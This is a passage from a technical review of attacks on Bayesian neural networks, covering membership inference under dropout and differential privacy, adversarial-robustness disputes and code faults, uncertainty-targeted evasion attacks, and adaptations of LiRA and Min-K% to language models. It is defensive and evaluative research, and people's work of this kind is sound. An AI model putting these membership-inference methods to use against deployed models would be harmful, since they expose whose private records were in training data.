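Dropout gave much protection only at very high rates. At a rate of 0.95, validation loss was almost unchanged on all three datasets, with the largest rise from 0.952 to 0.959 on the medical questions. At 0.99 the models got somewhat worse, and the AUCs for news articles and conversations were not far above chance. With 512 records on each side, the standard error is about 0.018, and picking the best of several attacks raises the AUC. The 0.602 on medical questions is more than five standard errors above 0.5, so those records still leaked. Ran and colleagues report no true-positive rates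 at low false-positive rates, so it's unclear whether dropout protects the most exposed records.

The results in the conversations column weaken the overfitting argument. At a rate of 0.95, the model did slightly better on validation texts than on training texts, yet the attack still reached 0.611. The gap between training and validation loss compares averages over two different sets of texts, whereas the attack compares losses on the same text. It can therefore detect a hard training text whose loss fell from 2.0 to 1.7, even though that loss is still higher than the loss on an easy text the model never saw.

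Ran and colleagues define dropout as switching off units at each training step, and *ML-Leaks* applies it in each training iteration, so both tested ordinary models and their results aren't evidence about Bayesian averaging. Galinkin's Bayesian networks kept dropout on during prediction as well as training, so their greater leakage doesn't contradict these results.

Dropout at prediction also gives no protection against the attacker in *LoRA-Leak*, who holds the weights and can turn it off. It could help only when the provider keeps the model behind an interface. We still need a comparison of the same fine-tuned language model with dropout only in training and with dropout in both training and prediction. None of the LoRA variants that Ran and colleagues tried keeps a distribution over weights.

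### One draw from the posterior

The most rigorous argument uses differential privacy, a guarantee about a randomised procedure, here the training procedure $A$. Let $X$ and $Y$ be any two datasets that differ in one record. $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(Y) \in S] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, swapping one person's record barely changes the distribution of trained models. The same guarantee holds for anything an attacker computes from the model, including a guess that a record was in the training data. With $\delta = 0$, the attacker's true-positive rate is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can identify at most about 2.7% of members.

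Differential privacy needs randomness, which practitioners usually add. *Privacy for Free* (Wang, Fienberg and Smola, 2015) points out that a draw from a posterior is already random. It proves that if the log-likelihood $\log p(x \mid \theta)$ lies between $-B$ and $B$ for every record $x$ and every setting $\theta$ of the weights, then releasing one draw from the exact posterior is $4B$-differentially private (with $\delta = 0$), whatever the prior.

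The proof is short. Replace record $x_k$ by $x'_k$ to turn dataset $X$ into $X'$, and compare the posterior densities at the same $\theta$:

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid X')}{p(\theta \mid X)} = \frac{p(x'_k \mid \theta)}{p(x_k \mid \theta)} \times \frac{Z(X)}{Z(X')}$$

The prior and the likelihoods of all the other records cancel. $Z$ is the constant that makes each posterior integrate to 1. Both likelihoods in the first fraction lie between $e^{-B}$ and $e^{B}$, so the fraction is at most $e^{2B}$. The integrals $Z(X)$ and $Z(X')$ differ only in the likelihood of the swapped record, which changes by a factor of at most $e^{2B}$ at each $\theta$, so their ratio is also at most $e^{2B}$. The product is at most $e^{4B}$.

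The theorem is correct, but its guarantee is often too weak to be useful. If a classifier never gives the right label a probability below 1%, then $B = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$ and $e^{\varepsilon} = e^{4B}$ is 100 million. Even for a classifier that always gives each of two labels a probability of 50%, and so reveals nothing about its training data, the theorem guarantees only $\varepsilon = 4\ln 2 \approx 2.8$, which would allow a true-positive rate of up to 16% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

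Wang and colleagues propose multiplying the log-likelihood by $\varepsilon/4B$ before sampling, which achieves any chosen $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $B = 4.6$, each record then counts about an eighteenth as much as before. In well-behaved models with few parameters, the variance of the estimate rises to about 19 times the best achievable, so accuracy falls sharply at about the point where the privacy guarantee becomes useful.

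### What breaks for neural networks

A neural network's log-likelihood is unbounded, because the loss goes to infinity as the probability of the right answer goes to zero. Setting a minimum probability imposes a bound, but for text this bound grows with length, because a document's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens. If a record is a 500-token document, $B$ is 500 times the bound for one token.

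Wu and colleagues' own theorem about SGLD has the same weakness. It bounds how far the best attacker's belief in membership can rise above the base rate, and the main term of the bound is $\frac{B}{4}(e^{2B}-1)$. A probability can't rise by more than 1, and this term exceeds 1 once $B$ is above about 0.86. The theorem therefore constrains the attacker only if the model always gives the correct label a probability of at least about 42%.

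The guarantee covers one draw, which is a single set of weights and therefore an ordinary model with a random element in its training. Bayesian predictions average over several draws, and the privacy losses of the draws add up, so ten draws have a total loss of $40B$ under the basic rule. A provider can draw ten weight settings once and answer any number of queries from them with no further privacy loss, but making fresh draws for each query keeps adding to the total. In the limit of infinitely many draws, the prediction is the exact posterior average, which has no randomness left, so no finite $\varepsilon$ holds if swapping a record changes that average at all.

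Third, nobody can draw from the exact posterior of a neural network. Wang and colleagues show that a close approximation is enough: if the sampler's distribution is within $\delta$ of an $\varepsilon$-private posterior for every dataset, the sampler is $(\varepsilon, (1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta)$-private. But getting that close is hard for a neural network. Heller and Fetaya (2021), in *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?*, quote a bound on the number of steps SGLD needs that grows like $e^{32LR^2}$, where $L$ measures how steep the posterior's log-density can be and $R$ is the radius of its irregular region. With $LR^2 = 1$, that factor alone is about 80 trillion.

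Stopping SGLD early can give much weaker privacy than either running it to convergence or not running it at all. Heller and Fetaya prove this for a regression with a single weight, where they can compute the weight's distribution at every step. In their example, with about 18 million data points, one draw from the true posterior is $(0.5, 0.001)$-private, but a run of SGLD that stops after 48 passes through the data is not even $(38, 0.001)$-private. The gap between the two privacy levels can be made arbitrarily large. Roughly, the weight starts near zero, far from its final value, and changing one record alters how fast it moves. Partway through, two runs on datasets that differ in one record have clearly different weights, and the noise is too small to hide the difference. By the end, both runs have reached nearly the same distribution.

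This artificial worst case doesn't show that SGLD leaks on real data, where Wu and colleagues measured less leakage than with ordinary training. It does show that being approximately Bayesian doesn't by itself guarantee privacy. Galinkin's result doesn't contradict the theorem, because Monte Carlo dropout samples around one trained solution and meets none of the theorem's conditions. The theorem would favour a Bayesian model with a capped loss, a scaled-down likelihood, few draws and a sampler known to be close to the posterior. Some small statistical models meet these conditions, but no large language model does.

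Noise can provide the guarantee even when the sampler has not converged. Wang and colleagues also give a version of SGLD that adds enough noise at each step to mask any single record's effect on the gradient, provided that effect is bounded. The privacy then comes from the noise, and non-Bayesian models can be trained the same way. Ran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 with this kind of noise, and no attack got above an AUC of 0.539. However, with $\varepsilon = 10$ the validation loss on the news articles rose from 1.098 to 1.223, and training took between 7 and 31 times as long, depending on the dataset. In principle, $\varepsilon = 10$ still lets one record change the odds by a factor of 22,000, so the measured leak was far smaller than the guarantee allowed.

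## The dispute over Bayesian resistance to adversarial inputs

Galinkin attacked Bayesian and ordinary image classifiers using only the labels they output, and found little difference in how well they resisted. Other researchers had predicted a large difference, and two groups had proved theorems supporting that prediction. Both theorems describe idealised networks that nobody can train, so the dispute is mostly about how much of the protection carries over to real ones.

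### Perfect model uncertainty

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, count an input as adversarial only if the model gives it a confident answer. The input may be far from the training data, such as random noise that the model confidently labels a cat, or it may be a slightly changed image that the model confidently puts in a different class from the original. A change that only makes the model unsure does not count as a successful attack. This definition suits a system that can pass doubtful cases to a person, but it is of little use where the system must always answer.

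They consider two classes and call an answer confident when one class gets a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, for example 0.9 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They assume that the model gives the right label a probability of exactly 1 on every training point and on every transformed copy that keeps the same label, such as a digit shifted sideways. They also assume that its model uncertainty exceeds $H(\varepsilon)$, which in this example is the entropy of a 0.9–0.1 prediction, everywhere except in small balls around those points.

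The proof relies on the model's output varying continuously with its input. Around each training point there is then a ball in which the correct label has a probability above 0.9, so no input inside a ball is adversarial. Outside the balls, model uncertainty is above $H(0.1) = 0.325$ nats. Total entropy is at least as large as model uncertainty, so neither class can reach a probability of 0.9. The model therefore either classifies an input correctly or gives an uncertain prediction.

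The transformations rule out the trivial solution of a model that rejects everything except near-copies of its training data. Gal and Smith illustrate this with points on two concentric spheres, one sphere per class. A rotation-invariant model needs only one training point from each sphere, because rotating that point produces all the others.

The proof depends mostly on the assumption that uncertainty rises fast enough away from the data, which is what one would like to prove about a real network. Gal and Smith acknowledge this and say they have not proved that such a network exists. They also assume that a training point's label is correct throughout the ball around it, although the model's own confidence sets the ball's size.

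They tested how close a real network comes by training a small Bayesian classifier on 5,000 synthetic digits with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They attacked it with a gradient method that carries momentum from step to step, drawing a new network from the posterior for each gradient. With pixel changes of up to 0.1, the attack changed the label of 14% of the images, against 52% for an ordinary network. With changes of up to 0.2, the figures were 32% and 97%. Random noise of the same two sizes changed 10% and 23% of the Bayesian network's labels, so the attack was only a little better than noise. But the gradient of one sampled network is a poor guide to the average of many, so the attack may have been weak. The Bayesian network was also much more sensitive to noise than the ordinary one, whose labels changed on only 3% of the noisy images.

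Gal and Smith were less confident about approximations that need little computation. On ordinary MNIST digits, Monte Carlo dropout had "holes", regions far from the training data where its model uncertainty fell to nearly zero while that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed high. They searched a two-dimensional map of the image space for these holes, without using gradients, and found meaningless images that the dropout network classified confidently. Averaging several dropout networks filled some of the holes.

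### Gradients that cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, make a different argument, about the gradients that most attacks follow. It relies on the data manifold, the set of inputs that the data source can actually produce. Images of digits occupy only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel settings, and adversarial changes often point off that surface. Their theorem states that, at almost every point $x$ on the manifold, the input gradient of the loss averages to zero over the posterior:

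$$\left\langle \nabla_x L(x, w) \right\rangle_{p(w \mid \mathcal{D})} = 0$$

The theorem assumes unlimited training data lying on a smooth manifold, a network wide enough to represent any function the proof needs, training that reaches the best possible fit, and a prior that favours no weights over others.

Suppose the data lie along a horizontal line in a plane. A network that fits perfectly has zero loss all along the line, so moving an input left or right doesn't change the loss, and any gradient must point straight up or down. The training data don't constrain what the network does above or below the line. If one network's gradient there is +3, then some other setting of the weights gives the same predictions on the line and a gradient of −3. The two settings fit the data equally well and have equal prior probability, so they have equal weight in the posterior and their gradients cancel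 when averaged. An ordinary network uses only one of these settings, so its gradient doesn't cancel.

Carbone and colleagues stress that no real network reaches this limit and that they know of no rigorous way to tell how close one is. The theorem also covers only points on the manifold, while projected gradient descent often starts from a random point near the image, which is usually off the manifold. In addition, a zero gradient at the image does not limit the loss a short distance away.

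### The experiments offered in support

Carbone and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with variational inference. They attacked 500 images per network, averaging gradients over 250 posterior samples and letting each pixel change by up to 0.1. On MNIST with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the network classified 96.0% of the images correctly after the one-step gradient-sign attack and 97.0% after projected gradient descent. They also trained more than 1,000 networks of different designs. Among those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the more accurate networks were also more robust, whereas in ordinary networks accuracy and robustness traded off. Networks trained with variational inference largely showed the same trade-off as ordinary ones.

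Carbone and colleagues' own control casts doubt on the 97.0% accuracy under gradient attack. When they moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, accuracy on the same network fell to 85.0%. Real robustness was therefore at most about 85%, and the gradient attack, which was designed to find harmful changes of the same size, missed some that existed. Random changes lowered accuracy more than projected gradient descent did in three of the four settings. Carbone and colleagues read this as a sign that the gradients had vanished, as their theorem predicts, but a fault in the attack would produce the same result.

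A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), reports that Bayesian networks also resist attacks that use no gradients. The theorem doesn't predict this, since it concerns only gradients.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested larger networks on photographs of German traffic signs and satellite images of aircraft. After projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.1, the ordinary network classified 2.43% of the traffic signs correctly and the Bayesian networks between 73% and 79%. On the satellite images, the ordinary network scored 1.81% and the Bayesian networks between 21% and 28%. But Pang and colleagues computed every adversarial image against the ordinary network and then tested the Bayesian networks on the same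 images. The results therefore show that these images often fail to transfer to a different network, but not how a Bayesian network fares when the attacker targets it directly. A second ordinary network, trained from a different random start, would have been a useful control, because some of the images would probably have failed to fool it too.

### Three faults in the code

Feng and colleagues found three faults in the public code behind the two papers on vanishing gradients. Each fault weakened the attack and so made the models look more robust.

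The code applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, and standard attack software applies it automatically, but Bayesian models already output averaged probabilities. With ten classes, the second softmax reduces a probability of 100% for one digit to 23%. The loss that the attacker is trying to raise can then vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, instead of from zero to infinity.

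The networks also produced raw scores too large for the calculation's numerical precision. If the correct class leads by 20, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1 and the gradient becomes zero, so the attack has no direction to follow, however vulnerable the network is. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the unmodified network.

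The third fault is that the code averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses, so the attack tried to maximise the average loss instead of the loss of the averaged prediction. If two posterior samples assign the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged prediction is 0.5 and its loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$. The separate losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204.

An attacker who maximises the networks' average loss, rather than the loss of their averaged prediction, wastes effort on networks that are already fooled. Suppose two networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Lowering the second network's probability to 0.01 raises the average loss to 2.355 but reduces the averaged prediction only from 0.5 to 0.455. Lowering the first network's probability to 0.5 instead raises the average loss only to 1.498 but cuts the averaged prediction to 0.3,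 so the average loss favours the less damaging change. In the limit that the theorem describes, the two objectives have the same gradient on the data manifold because all the networks make the same predictions there. Real networks disagree, so the gradients differ.

### The re-run and the new comparison

After the faults were corrected, projected gradient descent reduced the accuracy of the MNIST network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to 2.19%, compared with the 97.0% Carbone and colleagues had reported. It reduced the accuracy of the network trained with variational inference to 0.07%, compared with the reported 93.8%.

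The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Feng and colleagues give a pixel limit of 0.3 for their re-run and Carbone and colleagues used 0.1. Some of the fall must come from the larger limit. Fashion-MNIST is a fairer comparison because both groups used a limit of 0.1 there. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo under projected gradient descent, and Feng and colleagues measured 6.73% on a network of their own. Feng and colleagues also ran the code for a 2021 paper by some of the researchers on Carbone's paper, and that code had the same softmax and gradient faults. With it, they got 40% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at this limit, and they put the corrected figure at around 6%. The faults therefore account for a large part of the reported robustness even when the limit stays the same.

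Feng and colleagues also trained new networks and attacked them by increasing the loss of the averaged prediction, using 10 posterior samples per step. Besides the methods already described, they used function-space variational inference, which fits a distribution over the functions a network can compute rather than over its weights. The table gives accuracy for the same small convolutional network when the attack can change each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST.

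| Model | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, unaltered | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.26% | 0.57% | 92.33% | 6.73% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% | 0.52% | 93.04% | 5.37% |
| Variational inference | 99.21% | 0.64% | 92.58% | 5.50% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.27% | 0.60% | 92.58% | 5.45% |
| Ordinary network | 99.34% | 1.10% | 92.27% | 8.02% |

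The ordinary network did slightly better under attack than every Bayesian one, though all of them did worse than random guessing. The results at smaller attack limits matter more, because a limit at which every model fails can't show which is more robust. At the smaller limits, accuracy varied a lot with the random seed and training settings, and Feng and colleagues found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, three Bayesian methods scored between 4.2% and 5.3% under attack, and the ordinary network scored 4.7%.

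They drew up seven rules for testing Bayesian models:

- Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, not the average of the losses.
- Apply softmax only once.
- Freeze the normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals, but keep random components such as dropout switched on.
- Watch the gradients throughout the attack, since they should never vanish.
- Raise the limit on changes until the model breaks. If it doesn't break, attack a single network drawn from the posterior.
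- If projected gradient descent fails, try a stronger standard suite of attacks such as AutoAttack.
- Design the attack for the whole system, including any step that uses uncertainty.

Researchers don't always attack the averaged prediction when they test a Bayesian network. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) tests robustness on medical records by running the one-step gradient-sign attack on each of 100 posterior networks separately and combining the outcomes.

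Feng and colleagues dispute only the claim that the experiments support the limit theorem, not the theorem itself. Their networks had only about 100,000 weights, so they leave open how large networks would behave under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They tested only images. The theorem is hard to apply to text because sentences don't form a smooth surface and a zero gradient wouldn't rule out a harmful swap of whole tokens.

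### Using uncertainty to detect attacks

A Bayesian model that gives wrong answers might still be useful if its uncertainty rose whenever someone tampered with the input. Smith and Gal had reported that uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout helped to detect adversarial photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax in Smith and Gal's code too, along with two other faults. The normalisation layers were still in training mode, so they used statistics from each batch of images. Because clean, noisy and adversarial images were in separate batches, the detector could have used those statistics to tell them apart. The code also clipped the noisy comparison images to values between 0 and 1, although their pixels ranged from 0 to 255, which made them all look much alike. With the faults corrected, detection was no better than chance.

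They then tested detection on their own networks. Half the test images were clean and half adversarial, and the system first rejected the images it was most uncertain about. The score is accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If every adversarial image fools the classifier, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible 12.5%. One attack, which they call PGD+, uses 40 steps to push the classifier toward a wrong answer and another 40 to lower its uncertainty, within the same limit on changes to the image.

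| Model | MNIST, one-step attack | MNIST, projected gradient descent | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.67% | 63.16% | 60.16% | 41.30% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% | 28.89% |
| Variational inference | 74.98% | 35.28% | 20.28% | 24.92% |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.53% | 38.79% | 17.52% | 24.17% |

Projected gradient descent usually defeated detection even though it targeted only accuracy, because a confident wrong answer also has low uncertainty. Feng and colleagues conclude that detection fails for every method. This conclusion is too strong for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which stayed above the 50% expected of a random detector on MNIST, though it fell below 50% on Fashion-MNIST. The better approximation to the posterior detected more attacks, but not enough to rely on.

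The one-step attack left detection mostly intact, so testing only weak attacks can easily make uncertainty look like a reliable warning. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports that uncertainty rose from 0.278 to 0.555 as the allowed change to a landmine image grew from 0.001 to 0.05. Its attacks, which included projected gradient descent, were designed to change the label but not to keep uncertainty low. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested three strong attacks of 100 steps each on CLIP, a non-Bayesian model that matches images to text, and found that accuracy and uncertainty both fell on most of 16 datasets.

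### Attacks aimed at the uncertainty itself

An attacker may care more about the uncertainty than about the label, for example to flood a human reviewer with false alarms or to slip an unfamiliar input past a filter. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, give a general method. The attacker picks a quantity $g$ that depends on the model's prediction, chooses a target value $G^*$ and solves

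$$\min_{x'} \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[g(x', y)\right] - G^* \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

where the expectation is over the Bayesian model's predictions, and $\|x'-x\|_2$ is the straight-line distance between the original input and the changed one. To make a digit classifier maximally unsure, the attacker sets the target to equal probabilities for all ten classes. The attacker needs only samples from the model's predictive distribution and the gradients of the sampled networks. The gradient of the objective is a product of two averages, so Arce and colleagues estimate each average from its own set of samples, since reusing one set would bias the result. A second version of the attack steers the whole predictive distribution towards a shape the attacker chooses.

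The test used a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST with variational inference. Without an attack, the network was fairly certain about digits and uncertain about images of letters, which it had never seen. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, less than 0.02 per pixel if spread evenly over the image, the attack raised the network's uncertainty on digits and nearly erased the difference in uncertainty between digits and letters. Lowering the uncertainty on letters was harder than raising it on digits.

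The attack also works on regression models. Arce and colleagues tested it on a Bayesian network that predicts wine quality from chemical measurements. Altering one wine's measurements with $\varepsilon = 0.7$ raised the predicted probability that its quality score exceeded 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9. In a related test, an attacker who knew the training data but not the network's design did almost as well as one who knew everything, so keeping the design secret would be a weak defence. Both networks were tiny (the wine model had three hidden units), so the effect sizes may not carry over to larger models.

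### Bayesian versions of adversarial training

Feng and colleagues note that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, is the only defence that has remained empirically robust at standard attack strengths. Several groups have tried to combine it with Bayesian averaging. An early attempt, Adv-BNN, seemed to beat ordinary adversarial training, but the attack used to test it drew only one new set of weights at each step, and a single draw can give the attack an unrepresentative direction.

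Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradients over several draws and repeated the test on STL-10, a set of small labelled photographs. With a pixel limit of 0.035, the Bayesian network's accuracy under attack fell from 37.6% to 30.3%, close to the 30.6% of an ordinary network with adversarial training. With a limit of 0.07, it fell from 21.1% to 8.6%, against 10.8% for the ordinary network. Using the stronger attack in training as well raised the Bayesian network's accuracy to 31.2% and 13.4%, a lead small enough that Zimmermann thought it might come from the choice of training settings. Averaging gradients removed the Bayesian network's advantage even though it is the weaker objective by Feng and colleagues' reasoning.

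Replacing training records with attacked ones also raises a question of principle, because the result no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, deal with this by making the attack part of the model. They assume that each training label $y_i$ came from a hidden, altered version $x'_i$ of the input, and that the attacker draws $x'_i$ from a probability distribution. Each record then contributes

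$$p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x'_i \mid x_i, \theta}\left[\, p(y_i \mid x'_i, \theta)\,\right]$$

to the likelihood, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Variational inference can then approximate the resulting posterior. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with one certain attack and one setting of the weights. They also prove that the sampler in Bayesian Adversarial Learning, an earlier method, combines conditional distributions that no single joint distribution could produce, so it doesn't sample from a valid posterior.

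On MNIST, an undefended Bayesian network correctly classified 96% of clean images but only 6% of images attacked with projected gradient descent, which could change each image by up to 2 in Euclidean distance. Training on a mixture of random attacks raised these figures to 97% and 70%, so the defence did not reduce accuracy on clean images. Ordinary adversarial training scored 87% and 14%, but this comparison is less convincing because that baseline was trained on one-step attacks, and one trained on stronger attacks might have done much better.

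Another of their defences does not change training. At prediction time, it tries to infer the original input by comparing the altered one with stored training images. The better of two versions had 81% accuracy under projected gradient descent but only 89% on clean images. The defence needs the whole training set for every prediction, which is a problem if that set is meant to stay private.

Some researchers look for formal guarantees instead. Such guarantees exist for neural networks, including Bayesian ones, but Feng and colleagues note that certified robustness holds only for much smaller changes than standard attack tests allow. Linear models are easier to analyse. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, use the fact that the worst attack on a linear model has an exact formula. If an attacker can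 move an input $x$ by a distance of up to $\delta$, the largest possible prediction error is

$$|y - x^\top\theta| + \delta\|\theta\|$$

where $\|\theta\|$ is the length of the weight vector. A model with an error of 0.5 and weights of length 2 can therefore have an error of at most 0.7 when $\delta = 0.1$. Sabanayagam and colleagues build a posterior from this worst-case error and derive bounds on its expected loss on new data, both with and without an attacker. In their experiments it was more robust than the standard posterior. A neural network has no such formula, because the direction of the worst change varies from one input to the next.

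## How membership attacks on images are adapted to text

Nearly all the evidence so far on attacks against Bayesian models comes from images. Membership attacks are easier to adapt to text than adversarial attacks, because they need only a score that tends to differ between members and non-members, and a language model produces such a score for every token. The hard part is combining hundreds of token scores into one decision about whether the document is a member.

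### LiRA on an image classifier

The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, usually called LiRA, has four steps on an image classifier:

1. Take a pool of images and train many reference models (256 for CIFAR-10), each on a random half of the pool. Every image is then in the training data of half the models, so the same set of models serves for all the images.
2. For the image in question, collect the probability $p$ that each reference model gives to the correct label, and convert it to $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
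3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the image and another to the rest.
4. Compute $\phi$ for the target model, and take the ratio of the two curves at that value.

Step 2 converts the probabilities because a trained classifier gives many images a probability close to 1, and a bell curve doesn't fit values squeezed against a limit. The new scale spreads these values out, so 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9.

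These details matter most at low false-positive rates. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a single loss threshold for all images identifies none of the members. A separate threshold for each image, midway between its two averages, identifies 1.7%. The conversion raises this to 1.9%, and fitting bell curves raises it to 5.6%. Also querying the models on flipped and shifted copies of the image, like those the classifier was trained on, raises it to 8.4%. With fewer than 64 reference models, the width of each image's curve is too uncertain, so the attack works better if all images share one width.

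The full attack has a practical drawback, since a new record requires new reference models that trained on it. An offline version uses only models that didn't, and measures how unusual the target's confidence would be for a non-member:

$$\Lambda_{\text{offline}} = 1 - \Pr\left[Z > \phi(p_{\text{target}})\right], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})$$

The result is close to 1 when the target is more confident on the record than almost any model that never trained on it. Carlini and colleagues found that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version caught at most 20% fewer members than the full attack when both used the same number of reference models.

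Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier tests often overstated LiRA's power, partly because they attacked models overconfident on their training records. They also found that the ratio of test loss to training loss is a good predictor of LiRA's success, so an auditor can roughly estimate the risk without running the attack.

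### From one label to hundreds of tokens

An image classifier makes one prediction per record. A language model makes one for each token, and the "correct label" each time is simply the next token in the text. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the loss on token $i$ and the usual summary, the sequence loss, are

$$\ell_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}), \qquad \bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i$$

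LiRA can run on $\bar{\ell}$ with the same four steps, but some of its refinements stop helping. A 500-token text with an average loss of 2 nats per token has a probability of $e^{-1000}$ under the model, so $1-p$ is practically 1 and $\phi(p)$ is just the total loss with its sign changed. Hayes and colleagues instead averaged the model's raw scores over the sequence. Against a language model with 140 million weights, this gave an AUC of 0.576, compared with 0.678 for the loss. The flipped and shifted copies also have no close counterpart in text, because a language model normally trains on a text unaltered.

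Reference models also take far more compute to train for text than for images. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 of them, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights each. Increasing the number of reference models from one to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, from eight to 64 by another 7.6%, and from 128 to 256 by only 0.2%.

An attacker with only a few reference models can use RMIA, the robust membership inference attack. It divides the target model's score on a text by the reference models' average score, does the same for many other texts from the population, and reports the share of those texts that the first one beats. With four reference models, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.643, compared with 0.594 for LiRA. With 64, LiRA reached 0.678 and RMIA 0.658. RMIA also has trouble at very low false-positive rates. If the attacker compares each text with 10,000 others, RMIA's score can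 take only about 10,000 values, too few to separate the most exposed texts.

### How far apart members and non-members are

An invented example shows why the sequence loss is often a weak signal. Suppose that training on a document lowers its average loss by 0.022 nats per token. Suppose also that, once the attacker has allowed for how hard each document is, the losses of different documents still vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The scores of members and non-members then form two bell curves whose centres are

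$$d = \frac{0.022}{0.05} = 0.44$$

standard deviations apart. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(0.31)$, or about 0.62. To wrongly flag only 1% of non-members, the attacker must set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations beyond their average, and the share of members past that point is $1 - \Phi(2.33 - 0.44)$, about 3%. This attacker ranks documents noticeably better than chance and still misses 97% of the members.

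The attack does much worse if it doesn't adjust for how hard each text is to predict. The losses on a legal boilerplate clause and a poem can easily differ by a nat per token. If the raw losses have a spread of 0.5, the separation falls to 0.044, the AUC to 0.51 and the share of members caught to 1.1%, which is barely better than guessing. To catch half the members at the same false-positive rate, the attacker would have to get the spread below 0.01.

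Longer texts help in principle. If token losses fluctuated independently, a document four times as long would have half the spread, so the separation would double to 0.88 and the attack would catch about 7% of members. But tokens aren't independent, and a few with extreme losses can dominate the average.

### Attacks that train no reference models

Researchers have also looked for less demanding ways to reduce the spread or to find a part of the text where the drop is larger. The attacks below differ a good deal in what the attacker must obtain.

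| Attack | What the attacker needs | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Loss on the text | 1 |
| Loss over compressed length | Loss on the text | 1 |
| Min-K% | Probability of each token | 1 |
| Neighbourhood comparison | Loss on the text and on altered copies | About 101 |
| Window-based score | Loss on each token, from the target and from its pretrained base model | 2 |
| N-gram coverage | Text generated by the model | One per sampled continuation |

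The loss attack, run on $\bar{\ell}$, assumes that all texts are about equally hard to predict. This is false for almost any real collection, so the attack mostly picks out texts that are easy to predict.

One correction that takes little compute is to divide the loss by the text's length after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. Repetitive text has a low loss under any model, but it also compresses well. Suppose one passage has a total loss of 200 nats and compresses to 400 bytes, while a page that repeats one line has a total loss of 50 nats and compresses to 50 bytes. The loss attack flags the repetitive page. The ratio is 0.5 for the passage and 1.0 for the page, so the corrected attack flags the passage. This correction assumes that text that is hard to compress is also hard to predict. A famous quotation breaks that assumption, because any language model will predict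 it well but zlib will compress it no better than other prose.

Min-K% addresses a different problem. Most tokens reveal nothing about membership because almost any model will predict them, as with "States" after "United". *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung et al., 2025) describes the attack as using only the log-likelihood of the K% of tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Suppose a ten-token sentence has eight easy tokens with a loss of 0.2 each and two hard ones with losses of 6 and 4, and training on the sentence lowers the hard ones to 5 and 3. The average loss falls by 0.2, but the average over the hardest 20% falls by 1. This larger drop helps the attack only if the spread of scores between documents grows by a smaller factor than the drop does, and an unusual name or a typing error can make a text's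 hardest tokens very hard whether or not the model trained on it. A later version, Min-K%++, therefore compares each token's probability with the model's whole distribution over the vocabulary at that position, which requires the attacker to see that distribution.

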